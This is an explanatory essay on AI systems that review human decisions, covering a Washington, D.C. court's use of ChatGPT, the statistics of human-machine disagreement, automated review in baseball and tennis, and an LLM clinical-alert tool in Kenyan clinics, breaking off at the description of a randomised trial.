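# Using AI to second-guess human decisions in organisations and governments

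## What it means for a machine to review a human decision

Organisations and governments have begun to use artificial intelligence to check decisions already made by people such as umpires, doctors, judges, grant officers and managers. The system may be a set of cameras, a statistical model, or a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system that is trained on text and answers written instructions, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Sometimes the system's answer replaces the person's immediately, and sometimes somebody reads it first and decides what to do with it.

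A court case from Washington, D.C. shows the practice at its most informal. In September 2023, on a day that reached 98°F, Niya Ross left her dog Cinnamon in a parked car for over an hour with the windows a few inches open. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed the conviction by two votes to one, because the prosecution had shown neither how hot the car became nor any sign that Cinnamon had suffered. The dissenting judge, Judge Deahl, thought the danger was common knowledge, and he tested that belief by asking ChatGPT, in one sentence, whether leaving a dog in a car under those conditions was harmful. ChatGPT answered that it was "very harmful".

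In response, Deahl's colleagues asked ChatGPT what a ten-year-old car from an earlier case had been worth, and it estimated $3,000 to $5,000. The court had ruled in that case that the evidence could not prove a value of even $1,000, so ChatGPT's confident answer did not match what the law counts as proof. Deahl countered by adding the legal standard to his questions, and ChatGPT then hedged about the car but still gave a firm yes about the dog.

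### Review, advice and automation

Algorithmic review means that a system checks a decision a person has already made, and may flag, block or reverse it. Machine advice is a recommendation that a person receives before deciding, and under full automation no person decides. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) places algorithmic review between advice and automation, because the human acts first and the machine can change the outcome afterwards. In professional tennis, the case the paper studies, officials call a ball in or out without help from the camera system, which is used only when a player challenges the call.

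It matters whether a machine gives its view before or after a person decides, because earlier advice shapes the person's judgement. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) compared people and LLMs on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in supervising AI systems, such as whether a planned action is unsafe. On the questions that one model got wrong, groups of three unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, while groups who first saw a list of candidate answers from the model were right 20.6% of the time. This difference is what one would expect if people rely on what they have just read, though the comparison does not establish that the list caused it. When the machine reviews a decision afterwards, the person has at least formed a judgement without its advice.

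In the reverse arrangement, a machine decides or proposes and a person reviews. Facial recognition software, for example, often suggests a match that a person checks before anyone acts. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes research suggesting that how well this safeguard works depends heavily on the reviewer, because people vary widely in how well they tell faces apart. The two arrangements overlap when a machine objects to one person's decision and a second person rules on the objection, because the second person is reviewing a machine's output.

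### Four questions about any review

Arrangements for algorithmic review differ in many details, but four questions bring out most of what matters.

1. Who may start the review? This person or body is the invoker. It might be someone who lost by the decision, a superior, or whoever pays the bill.
2. What record does the machine work from?
3. What effect does its answer have? In a binding review the result replaces the human decision automatically. In an advisory review a person may accept or reject it.
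4. Who answers for the outcome if it turns out badly?

In the dog case, a member of the court consulted the AI. The record it received was a single sentence that omitted the shade that may have fallen on the car and the animal control officer's testimony that Cinnamon "looked fine". Its answer was advisory at most, and Deahl called the exercise "color commentary". The judges answered for the result under their own names, and Howard, who concurred, emphasized that nobody had delegated the decision.

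In 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British students' grades on the basis of each school's past results. The grades it first issued were lower than teachers had predicted for about 40% of students, according to the EU data protection supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). This came close to binding review of the teachers' judgement. The algorithm was applied to every student without anyone having to request it, and an external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used it. A machine working from a thin record may do little harm when a well-informed person reads its answer and can reject it, but in a binding review that answer decides the outcome.

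### Why disagreement does not prove human error

When a machine's answer differs from a person's, it is often too early to conclude that the person made a mistake. The most familiar reason is private information, meaning facts the person had and the machine did not. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) formalises this for judges who assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The machine's prediction is f(X), where X stands for recorded characteristics such as age and criminal history. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant facts missing from the data, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε for noise, such as the judge's fatigue or the defendant's manner.

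A disagreement between the machine and a judge doesn't reveal whether the judge acted on private information (U) or noise (ε). A judge who departs from the file because of something in the courtroom may have noticed a real fact, or may have reacted to the defendant's haircut. Private information could therefore justify any human decision, but the mere possibility of it doesn't prove that a decision was right. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) concluded from bail decisions that judges do tend to treat noise as if it were signal.

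People may also pursue aims that nobody gave the machine, which researchers call the omitted-payoff problem. A bail algorithm might predict crime in general, while the judge worries about violent crime or racial inequity. In sentencing, judges ordinarily weigh retribution and deterrence as well as risk. Even two parties who agree on the risk can disagree about what to do if only one of them thinks jailing a harmless person is worse than releasing a dangerous one. Similarly, in the dog case, ChatGPT answered whether the situation was harmful, while the court had to decide whether the prosecution had proved it.

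Records of human decisions don't show what would have happened if the human had decided differently. If a defendant was jailed until trial, for example, no one can observe whether he would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains, from experience with a small-loans company, that the problem is one-sided. The company could check the machine's judgment when it would have refused a loan the officer made, because there was a repayment record, but not when it would have made a loan the officer refused.

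Suppose officers refuse 300 of 1,000 applicants, and the machine would have accepted 100 of those. Those 100 loans were never made, so the records don't show how many would have defaulted. The outcomes of accepted applicants with similar files can serve as an estimate, except where the officers relied on something outside the file. Kleinberg and colleagues partly overcame this problem by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict ones would have jailed, and the outcomes of those releases are on record.

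More data of the same kind may not help. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, models a decision-maker and a rival adviser, each with partial information, and an observer who sees only how the chosen options turned out. The observer scores each round and averages the scores. If both parties commit at the same time, some scoring rule will identify the better-informed one in the long run. If the choice is whether to accept or reject a risky project, such a rule also exists when the adviser goes first. No such rule exists when the decision-maker goes first, as in algorithmic review. These results assume that both parties care only about winning the comparison. Even if they instead honestly choose what they think best, the observer still cannot tell from the record whether following the adviser would have gone better.

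Tennis escapes nearly all of this, which is why Almog and colleagues chose it: the cameras record where the ball landed whatever anyone called.

### How often the machine is right in a dispute

When a decision has a right answer, we can calculate how likely the human and the machine each are to be right when they disagree. Suppose the decision is yes or no, so that exactly one of them is right in any disagreement. Suppose also that the human is right 80% of the time and the machine 90%, and that their errors are independent, meaning that a human mistake on a case doesn't change the chance of a machine mistake on it.

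- Only the machine is right: 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18
- Only the human is right: 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08

The machine and the human disagree in 0.18 + 0.08 = 26% of cases, and the machine is right in 0.18 / 0.26 = 69% of those. Suppose the same machine now reviews a better human, who is right 95% of the time.

- Only the machine is right: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045
- Only the human is right: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095

If a human is right in 95% of yes-or-no decisions and a machine in 90%, and their errors are independent, they disagree in 14% of cases. The machine is right in 0.045 / 0.14 = 32% of those disagreements, so about two in three of its objections are wrong. In general, if the human is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, the machine is right in a share m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)] of disagreements. That share exceeds one half only when m is greater than h. A hospital or an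 agency therefore learns rather little from a vendor's claim of 90% accuracy until it knows how accurate its own staff are on the cases that go to review, which may be harder than average.

In practice, errors are seldom independent, because a hard case tends to be hard for everybody. In Shi and colleagues' data, unaided groups were right on 62.5% of the questions and the model on 65.3%. Only the humans were right on 12.7%, and only the model on 15.5%, so one side could have corrected the other on about 28% of the questions. If the errors had been independent, that share would have been about 46%. Shi and colleagues put the correlation between human and model errors at 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means identical errors. The last column of the table applies that correlation to the first worked example.

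| Per 1,000 decisions | Human 80%, machine 90%, independent | Human 95%, machine 90%, independent | Human 80%, machine 90%, correlation 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 855 | 769 |
| Only the machine right | 180 | 45 | 131 |
| Only the human right | 80 | 95 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 5 | 69 |
| Disagreements | 260 | 140 | 162 |
| Machine right when they disagree | 69% | 32% | 81% |

When the machine is more accurate than the human, correlation between their errors makes each of the machine's objections more likely to be right, but it makes the review less useful overall. The machine now catches 131 human errors, compared with 180 if the errors were uncorrelated. Agreement is also weaker evidence that a decision is right, since about 8% of the decisions on which both agree are wrong, up from under 3%.

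The overlap in errors could be much larger if the person drafted the original decision with an LLM. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three LLMs on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more of their errors when they come from the same company or are more accurate. If an official writes a ruling with one LLM and checks it with another, the check may be closer to the first model rereading its own work than to an independent review.

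### Giving way and holding out

In an advisory review, a person has to respond to the machine's objection. Deference means accepting the machine's answer because the machine gave it, without checking the reasons for it. An override is a person's decision not to follow that answer.

Deferring to the machine can improve accuracy. In the first example, a person who always deferred would rise from 80% to 90% accuracy, and one who could always tell which side was right would reach 98%. In the second, always deferring would lower a person's accuracy from 95% to 90%. With correlated errors, even a person who could always tell which side was right would reach only about 93%, because a mistake that both sides make draws no objection.

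Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, including when it is wrong. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires that overseers be able to stay aware of this bias and to disregard, override or reverse the output. But a formal power to override may have little effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor points out that operators hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge its output.

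Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means rejecting or ignoring a machine's output when it is right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign of over-reliance among judges who receive risk scores, but many overrides of the scores. It is harder to tell whether those overrides are under-reliance, for the same reasons that disagreement is hard to interpret.

### The case for review and the case against

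The argument for machine review starts from the flaws in unchecked human decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect experiments in which anchoring (an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it), framing and hindsight bias judges' decisions. Asylum judges rule very differently from one another even when cases are assigned at random. Judges who say they weigh many factors in setting bail appear to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. If a machine applies one rule to every file, its decisions will at least not vary with fatigue.

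The usual remedy, an appeal to other people, is slow and expensive. Ross waited more than 17 months from her arrest to her acquittal. Howard's concurrence describes a court that has had nine judgeships for about 55 years, two of them vacant at the time, while some of the courts and agencies it reviews have grown to more than 100 judges each. Howard saw real promise in AI tools for easing that strain. Cheap review could also cover decisions that nobody would have appealed.

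It is hard to know whether machine review improves decisions in fields where the outcome stays hidden. Review can also blur responsibility. The EDPS warns against using a human presence to deflect accountability for a system's decisions, and an official could presumably deflect accountability too, by pointing out that the machine did not flag the decision. Reversing a decision does not always undo the damage either. A tennis rally stopped by a wrong call cannot resume where it left off, and a patient or claimant may suffer greater harm before a wrong decision is reversed.

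People also decide differently when they know a machine will check their decisions. They might take less care because they trust it to catch their mistakes, or more care to avoid a public correction. Almog and colleagues found no sign that tennis officials took less care, but the officials did shift towards the kind of error that was less awkward to have reversed. In Babichenko's model, when there are two options, any scoring rule that reliably identifies the better-informed party also pushes a decision-maker who wants to win into choices that deliver at most half of the achievable benefit, which is what a coin toss would guarantee. This is an extreme case, since few real officials care only about their score, but an agency that ranks its staff by how often their decisions match the machine's would be moving towards it.

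## Baseball and tennis: players who can appeal to a machine

Some of the most detailed evidence on how people behave when a machine can overrule them comes from sport. Tennis players gained the right to appeal to a camera system in 2006, and Major League Baseball (MLB), the top professional league in North America, gave its players a similar right in 2026. In both sports the review is binding, and the player who requests it has a direct interest in the result.

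### How a baseball challenge works

When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire behind home plate decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an imaginary area above the plate. A pitch through the zone is a strike, and any other is a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. Under the Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) challenge system, a disputed pitch goes through four steps.

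1. The umpire calls a ball or a strike without help from the machine.
2. The batter, the pitcher or the catcher may challenge the call immediately, usually with a tap on the helmet. Managers, coaches and other players may not take part.
3. A public display shows where the cameras tracked the ball.
4. The call stands or changes, and the machine's ruling is final.

Each team starts the game with two challenges. It keeps a challenge that succeeds and loses one that fails, so there is no limit on successful challenges. A team with none left receives one for each extra inning, according to the *ABS Dashboard* on Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site.

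MLB could have let the machine call every pitch, as South Korea's top league has done since 2024. MLB commissioner Rob Manfred told reporters in July that the league had never promised perfection and wanted to let players revisit a call at an important moment. Newsday (2026) reported that he was "letting the dust settle" before going any further.

The umpire is still responsible for the original call, but a player who could have challenged a wrong call and didn't now arguably shares the blame. Players are also responsible for bad challenges. Jazz Chisholm Jr. of the New York Yankees said he was fined $1,000 for an especially poor one in April.

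### A strike zone made for the machine

Cameras can measure where a ball went, but people have to define the strike zone. The rulebook describes a three-dimensional region above home plate whose top and bottom depend on how the batter stands. The ABS zone is a flat, upright rectangle, 17 inches wide, across the middle of the plate. It runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's measured height, which is about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground for a batter six feet tall. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle, so the centre of the ball can pass almost an inch and a half outside it.

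MLB settled on this shape after testing several zones over seven years, and its officials described the choice as one of the hardest parts of the project, according to *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of the system's development. Earlier versions stayed closer to the rulebook's three-dimensional region and produced calls that players found unfamiliar. The league then moved the zone closer to the one umpires usually called, as Lee, Han and colleagues recount in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026).

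The machine therefore enforces a new rule, which MLB chose partly because it felt familiar. A curveball that clips the front of the rulebook zone but drops below it by the middle of the plate can be a strike under the old definition and a ball under the new one. Studies of umpires' past accuracy that measure 2019 calls against the 2026 zone will count some calls as errors that were correct at the time.

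### Which wrong calls players challenge

Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 per game, and the machine reversed the call in 5,686 of them (54%). Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49%, and pitchers, who seldom tried, 40%. These figures come from the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Batters seem to have improved with practice. They won 45% of their challenges in April and 51% in early June, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*. They did better in the playoffs than in the regular season, according to the Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026).

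Lee and colleagues studied the season up to August 24, by which point players had made 8,447 challenges in 1,974 games and won 53.6% of them. That percentage is not the umpires' error rate, because players pick out the calls they already suspect are wrong. In the part of the data used to study players' choices, teams with a challenge left could have disputed 146,725 calls, and players disputed 5% of them.

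Many wrong calls went unchallenged, even some that were wrong by a wide margin. When the umpire missed by one to three inches, batters challenged only about 19% to 30% of pitches wrongly called strikes, while pitchers and catchers challenged about 31% to 65% of those wrongly called balls. So a mistake that hurt the batter was more likely to stand than an equally large one that hurt the pitcher. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether this was because catchers see the pitch better, or because the two sides think about challenging at different moments or value a reversal differently.

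The limit on challenges gives players a reason to hold back. Let p be the chance that a challenge succeeds, G the value to the team of reversing the call, and V the value of still having that challenge later in the game. A challenge is worth making when

pG > (1 − p)V, or equivalently p > V / (G + V).

If reversing the call is worth as much as keeping the challenge, the player needs a better than even chance of being right. If reversing the call is worth three times as much, a 25% chance is enough. Challenges with a low chance of success therefore make sense late in a game, when an unused challenge is about to expire, and on pitches that decide whether the batter is out.

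Baseball Reference's figures through mid-June fit this reasoning. Teams that still had both challenges won 60% of the ones they made in the first inning and 36% in the ninth. Players won 38% of their challenges with three balls and two strikes, when the next call ends the batter's turn, compared with 59% on the first pitch. So when challenges are limited, players use them on doubtful claims about important calls as well as on the most obvious mistakes.

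Lee and colleagues found that teams with one challenge left used it almost as readily as teams with two, except when a reversal already looked likely, so fear of running out explains less than one might expect. The limits on what players can see seem to be a bigger obstacle. Lee and colleagues predicted each call's chance of reversal in two ways, first from the exact location of the pitch and then only from information that a player would have had at the time. Across the middle of the range of predicted chances, players' challenge rates varied by about 6 percentage points with the prediction based on location and by about 21 with the one based on players' information. Even when that information pointed strongly to a mistake, players usually let the call stand.

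Some teams were much better at challenging calls than others. By Baseball Savant's calculations, the Cincinnati Reds gained a net 16.8 runs from challenges over the season, while Cleveland lost 13.4. Every team had the same right to review, but how much it helped depended on the judgement of the players who used it.

### How umpires moved towards the machine's zone

Umpires changed how they called pitches in 2026, including the great majority that nobody challenged. To measure the change, Lee and colleagues used 4,114,256 called pitches from 2015 to 2026, by 141 umpires. For each edge of the zone they fitted a curve for the probability of a strike call:

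Pr(strike) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ))

Here d is how far inside the machine's boundary the pitch passed, in inches, with negative numbers for pitches outside. The umpires' own dividing line sits α inches outside that boundary, and σ measures how blurred their line is. A pitch σ inches inside the umpires' line is called a strike about 73% of the time, and one σ inches outside it about 27% of the time. The full model also adjusts for other factors, including the count of balls and strikes, the individual umpire and changes in the official zone.

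In 2026 α fell below the level predicted from the previous eleven seasons, especially at the bottom and outside edges, where umpires had been most generous to pitchers. The blur, σ, stayed close to its earlier trend. Umpires had moved their line towards the machine's but had not become noticeably better at telling which side of it a pitch was on.

The change shows in the calls on four-seam fastballs, the most common pitch in the data, that passed within three inches of an edge of the strike zone. Umpires called strikes on 41.9% of those outside the machine's zone between 2015 and 2025, and on 25.0% in 2026. The share of pitches inside the zone that they called balls barely changed, from 15.3% to 15.4%. On changeups, which are slower, that share rose from 13.3% to 18.1%. If umpires had simply become more accurate, both kinds of mistake should have become less common.

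Before 2026, umpires tended to call a smaller strike zone for batters with several All-Star selections than for less celebrated ones. This favouritism then shrank, but umpires still called the widest zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and the narrowest when he had no balls and two strikes.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the threat of review, because the new zone and the new challenges were introduced together, for every umpire at once, which leaves no comparison group. Pitchers and catchers were more likely to challenge a pitch wrongly called a ball than batters were to challenge one wrongly called a strike, so an umpire who only wanted to avoid reversals had some reason to call more strikes. Umpires instead became less willing to call them, which is some evidence that the change came from the new zone rather than the threat of review.

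Challenges may still affect umpires within a game. According to Almog and colleagues, *Avoiding Being Caught* (Michopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that unequal pressure from challenges can shift an umpire's threshold during play. This could happen, for example, when the fielding team has run out of challenges but the batting team has not. The batter can then challenge a wrongly called strike, but the fielding team can't challenge a wrongly called ball, so an umpire who dislikes public correction has a reason to lean towards calling balls.

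Lee and colleagues found that after the machine changed a ball to a strike, umpires called a slightly larger strike zone for the rest of the game, but only at the edge where the mistake had happened. Umpires seemed to call a smaller zone after a strike was changed to a ball, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. The researchers did not detect either change at the start of the umpire's next game, though they could have missed a small one. They compared reversed calls with challenged calls that stood, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

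### Tennis officials and the less awkward mistake

The effect of review is easier to isolate in tennis, because the line is painted on the court and did not change when review began. Almog and colleagues examined 698 men's singles matches from the years around the introduction of review, 109 from tournaments without player challenges and 589 from tournaments with them. The camera system, Hawk-Eye, reconstructs the ball's path from six to ten cameras, with an average error of 3.6 mm according to the company. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost a challenge only if it failed.

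The Hawk-Eye records gave the location of each bounce but not the officials' calls, so the researchers inferred the calls from the outcome of each point. If a ball landed out and the player who hit it still won the point, for example, the officials must have treated it as in. Records of players' challenges then showed which calls the machine had changed, and the researchers checked their method against match videos.

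Once players could challenge calls, officials called more of the closest balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the share wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points.

Both figures are imprecise, with standard errors of 3.4 points. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if review had no effect, is 0.052 for the rise and 0.256 for the fall. The evidence for the overall shift is stronger. The change just outside the line exceeded the average change in the first 40 mm inside it by 14.5 points, with a p-value of 0.034. When the analysis includes only tournaments observed both with and without review, the gap is in the same direction but shrinks to 10.2 points, with a p-value of 0.152, so its size is uncertain.

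Almog and colleagues attribute the shift to what happens after each kind of reversal. If officials let play continue and Hawk-Eye shows the ball was out, the challenger ordinarily wins the point and the matter is closed. But if officials call a ball out and it was in, they have stopped a rally that should have gone on. The chair umpire must then judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either award the point or order a replay. The players may dispute that ruling in front of the crowd. An official who is unsure can avoid this risk by letting play continue.

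The correction rates for each kind of mistake support this account. Within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 33.8% of wrong "in" calls but only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls. Umpires leaned towards "in", although simply wanting fewer reversals would have given them reason to lean towards "out". This suggests that they cared more about how unpleasant a reversal was than about how often one happened. A senior official from the period also told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

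Officials' behaviour within matches suggests the same. After a reversed "out" call, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later close balls in than after an "out" call that was upheld on challenge. After a reversed "in" call, they were 6.7 points less likely to do so than after an upheld one, though this evidence is weaker (p = 0.078). Players choose which calls to challenge, so these associations don't establish that the reversals caused the changes.

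Within 100 mm of the line, the officials' error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, with a standard error of 0.8, so there is no clear sign that review made them more careless overall. On shots other than serves, the error rate fell by 2.3 points, perhaps because closer attention helps with slower balls. Serves averaged 150 km/h, against 83 km/h for other shots, and the error rate on them did not change overall. But on serves within 20 mm of the line, it rose by 7.3 points from 32%.

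### When review is worth paying for

An organisation considering buying a review system might count the mistakes its staff make now and estimate how many the system would correct. Almog and colleagues call this the engineering benchmark and show how it can mislead when staff start making different mistakes. The table gives their figures for balls within 100 mm of the line. The middle column applies the correction rates above to the mistakes officials made before review existed.

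| Wrong calls left standing, per 100 close calls | Without review | Engineering benchmark | Observed with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "in" calls | 5.6 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Wrong "out" calls | 8.3 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 10.2 | 9.0 |

Most mistakes on close balls went uncorrected, even with a nearly perfect machine available, because players didn't challenge them. The benchmark predicts that review will remove 3.7 mistakes per 100 close calls, but the actual reduction was 4.9 because officials also made fewer mistakes in their initial calls. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and corrections cost nothing, an organisation could justify spending about 32% more on review than the benchmark implies.

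In 2007 Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 to run on one court for a week. Almog and colleagues assume 625 close calls in that time, or $80 per call. At that price, review pays for itself if each avoided mistake is worth at least $1,645. The figure would be $2,174 on the benchmark.

The general condition allows for mistakes that do different amounts of harm and for corrections that cost something. For each type of mistake j, let E⁰ be the share of calls that officials get wrong without review and E¹ the share they get wrong with it. Let η be the fraction of those mistakes that review corrects, w the loss from a mistake that stands, and k the cost of putting right one that review catches. Review is worth its cost per call, H, when

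H < Σⱼ [E⁰ⱼwⱼ − E¹ⱼ((1 − ηⱼ)wⱼ + ηⱼkⱼ)].

The first term is the loss without review. The second is the loss with review, which comes from mistakes that are left uncorrected and the trouble of correcting the rest. The engineering benchmark uses E⁰ in both places.

The officials' response can also weaken the case for review. Compared with the benchmark, it left 0.4 more wrong "in" calls per hundred and 1.6 fewer wrong "out" calls. If a wrong "in" call does more than about four times the harm of a wrong "out" call, that change does more harm than good. Suppose an organisation loses $4,000 from each wrong "in" call and $400 from each wrong "out" call. It would buy the system if it relied on the engineering benchmark, but with the mistakes that officials actually made under review, the system would cost more than it saved. A ratio of ten to one is high for tennis, but many people would consider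 convicting an innocent defendant at least ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

If correcting a mistake costs as much as leaving it alone, catching mistakes brings no benefit, and review can be worthwhile only if it makes staff more accurate in the first place. In the tennis figures, avoiding a mistake would then have to be worth about $5,650 to justify review.

These calculations use raw error rates, without the adjustments used in the 8.6- and 4.1-point estimates, so the dollar amounts are only illustrative. They also assume that the fraction of mistakes corrected stays the same when officials change their behaviour.

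### Umpires who lost skill

Officials who work with a machine may become worse at the job over time, a worry that also arises for doctors. Cho (2024), in *Essays on Human Capital*, studied professional baseball umpires whose leagues gave them automated help with ball-strike decisions and later withdrew it. Their accuracy rose while they had the help, then fell well below its original level when the help ended.

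The decline was steeper for umpires who had used the system longer. Those who had used it for a full season had not completely recovered by the end of the next one. Cho compared the decline with what happened after the season cancelled during the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that lack of practice did not fully explain it. The umpires also got worse at judging whether a runner was safe, which is a separate skill.

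The umpires Cho studied had automated help in making the call, whereas an umpire in the 2026 challenge system makes every call alone, and the machine then reviews about four a game. This may protect umpires' skill. Lee and colleagues' measure of how sharply umpires separate balls from strikes kept to its earlier trend, and Almog and colleagues found no overall decline in tennis. However, the baseball evidence covers less than one season of challenges, and Cho's results suggest that the length of exposure matters.

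### Why sport is an easy case

In both sports, the calls that players can appeal to a machine have a measurable right answer, and the umpire has almost no information that the machine lacks, so when their calls differ, the umpire is nearly always wrong. The machine is also fast enough to correct the call before play moves on. Few of the decisions that organisations would like to check have all these features.

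The accuracy of the machine probably shapes how officials respond to it. As Almog and colleagues point out, people who face a less reliable system can reasonably contest its judgement or blame a reversal on its errors, so they might have less reason to change their own decisions. People who hate being corrected may also leave the job, though tennis officials did not do so in noticeable numbers in those years.

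During the study period, players could not appeal to the machine on clay, where the ball leaves a mark that they could already ask the umpire to inspect. Lars Graf, one of the most experienced officials on the men's tour, explained that officials had decided against Hawk-Eye on clay because "it might not agree with the mark the umpire ...".

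## Kenyan clinics: an AI that checks the clinician during the visit

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an LLM to check its clinicians' decisions during the patient's visit. The review starts automatically and the clinician is free to ignore it, whereas in tennis and baseball a player has to ask for a review and the machine's answer is final. Researchers can't check a clinician's decision against a recording, as they could a line call, so they have had to rely on doctors' opinions of the records and on what happened to the patients.

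Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship, and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Vyonne Njeri, one of these officers, says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without specialist backup.

### How AI Consult works

The tool, called AI Consult, is part of the electronic patient record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. When an officer fills in an important field, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medications, and moves to another, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The model's standing instructions describe Penda's clinics and Kenyan treatment guidelines, and include examples of problems at each level of severity.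 The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

- Green means no concern, and the officer sees a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the officer may open or ignore.
- Red means a likely risk to the patient's safety. A pop-up appears, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing.

After acknowledging a red alert, the officer can change the decision or keep it. Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate, with a suggestion to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

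Each check covers something the officer has already written, but an alert about the symptoms can appear before the officer makes a diagnosis, and it then serves as advice from the AI on that decision. The model receives only what the officer typed, so it can't flag a symptom that nobody asked about.

Officers remain responsible for their decisions, and AI Consult cannot refuse a prescription. By contrast, payers such as Medicare, the US public insurer, now use AI to help decide whether to pay for what a doctor ordered. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

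### Why Penda made the review automatic

In the first version, launched in February 2024, officers had to press a button to get feedback. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Some officers used it only for complex cases, and others skipped it when they felt confident. An officer who is confident but wrong has no reason to ask for a second opinion, so Penda removed the button in January 2025.

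Automatic review created a different risk, that staff would stop reading the alerts. Penda had first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the checks earlier. The designers also adjusted what triggered a red alert, mostly by changing the examples in the model's instructions. Missing vital signs still triggered one, but Penda relaxed the standard for patient histories because gaps in them were setting off too many red alerts and meeting the standard would have changed officers' note-taking too drastically.

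Even so, officers largely ignored the alerts at first. Penda tracked how many visits ended with at least one red alert unresolved. For comparison, the software ran the same checks silently for officers who didn't have the tool. At the start, that share of visits was 35% to 40% in both groups.

Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached officers individually, and told them how their share of unresolved red alerts ranked among their peers. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Ranking officers this way carries some risk, because an officer can clear an alert by treating the patient differently or by typing words that make it go away.

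Physicians who later reviewed the records found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green, so a green result was weak reassurance. The colours did not predict errors in the choice of tests.

### The 2025 quality-improvement study

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to about half the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

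In the main period, after the coaching began, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Before the coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4%, too little to distinguish from chance.

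Among officers with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check gave a red alert in at least one category also fell, from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. This looks like learning, the opposite of the skill loss Cho found among umpires, though the officers may partly have learned to write notes that the model would rate well.

The study has several weaknesses. OpenAI, which sells the model, paid for the research, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. The raters judged written records, and the tool encouraged officers to write longer ones, so some of the improvement could be better documentation of the same care. When Korom and colleagues had two LLMs grade the records, the LLMs' grades showed larger reductions in treatment errors than the physicians' did, possibly because LLMs grade notes more favourably when they were written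 with another LLM's feedback.

The physicians often disagreed with each other about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement beyond chance was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

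### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether the tool helped patients. Their trial randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the trial.

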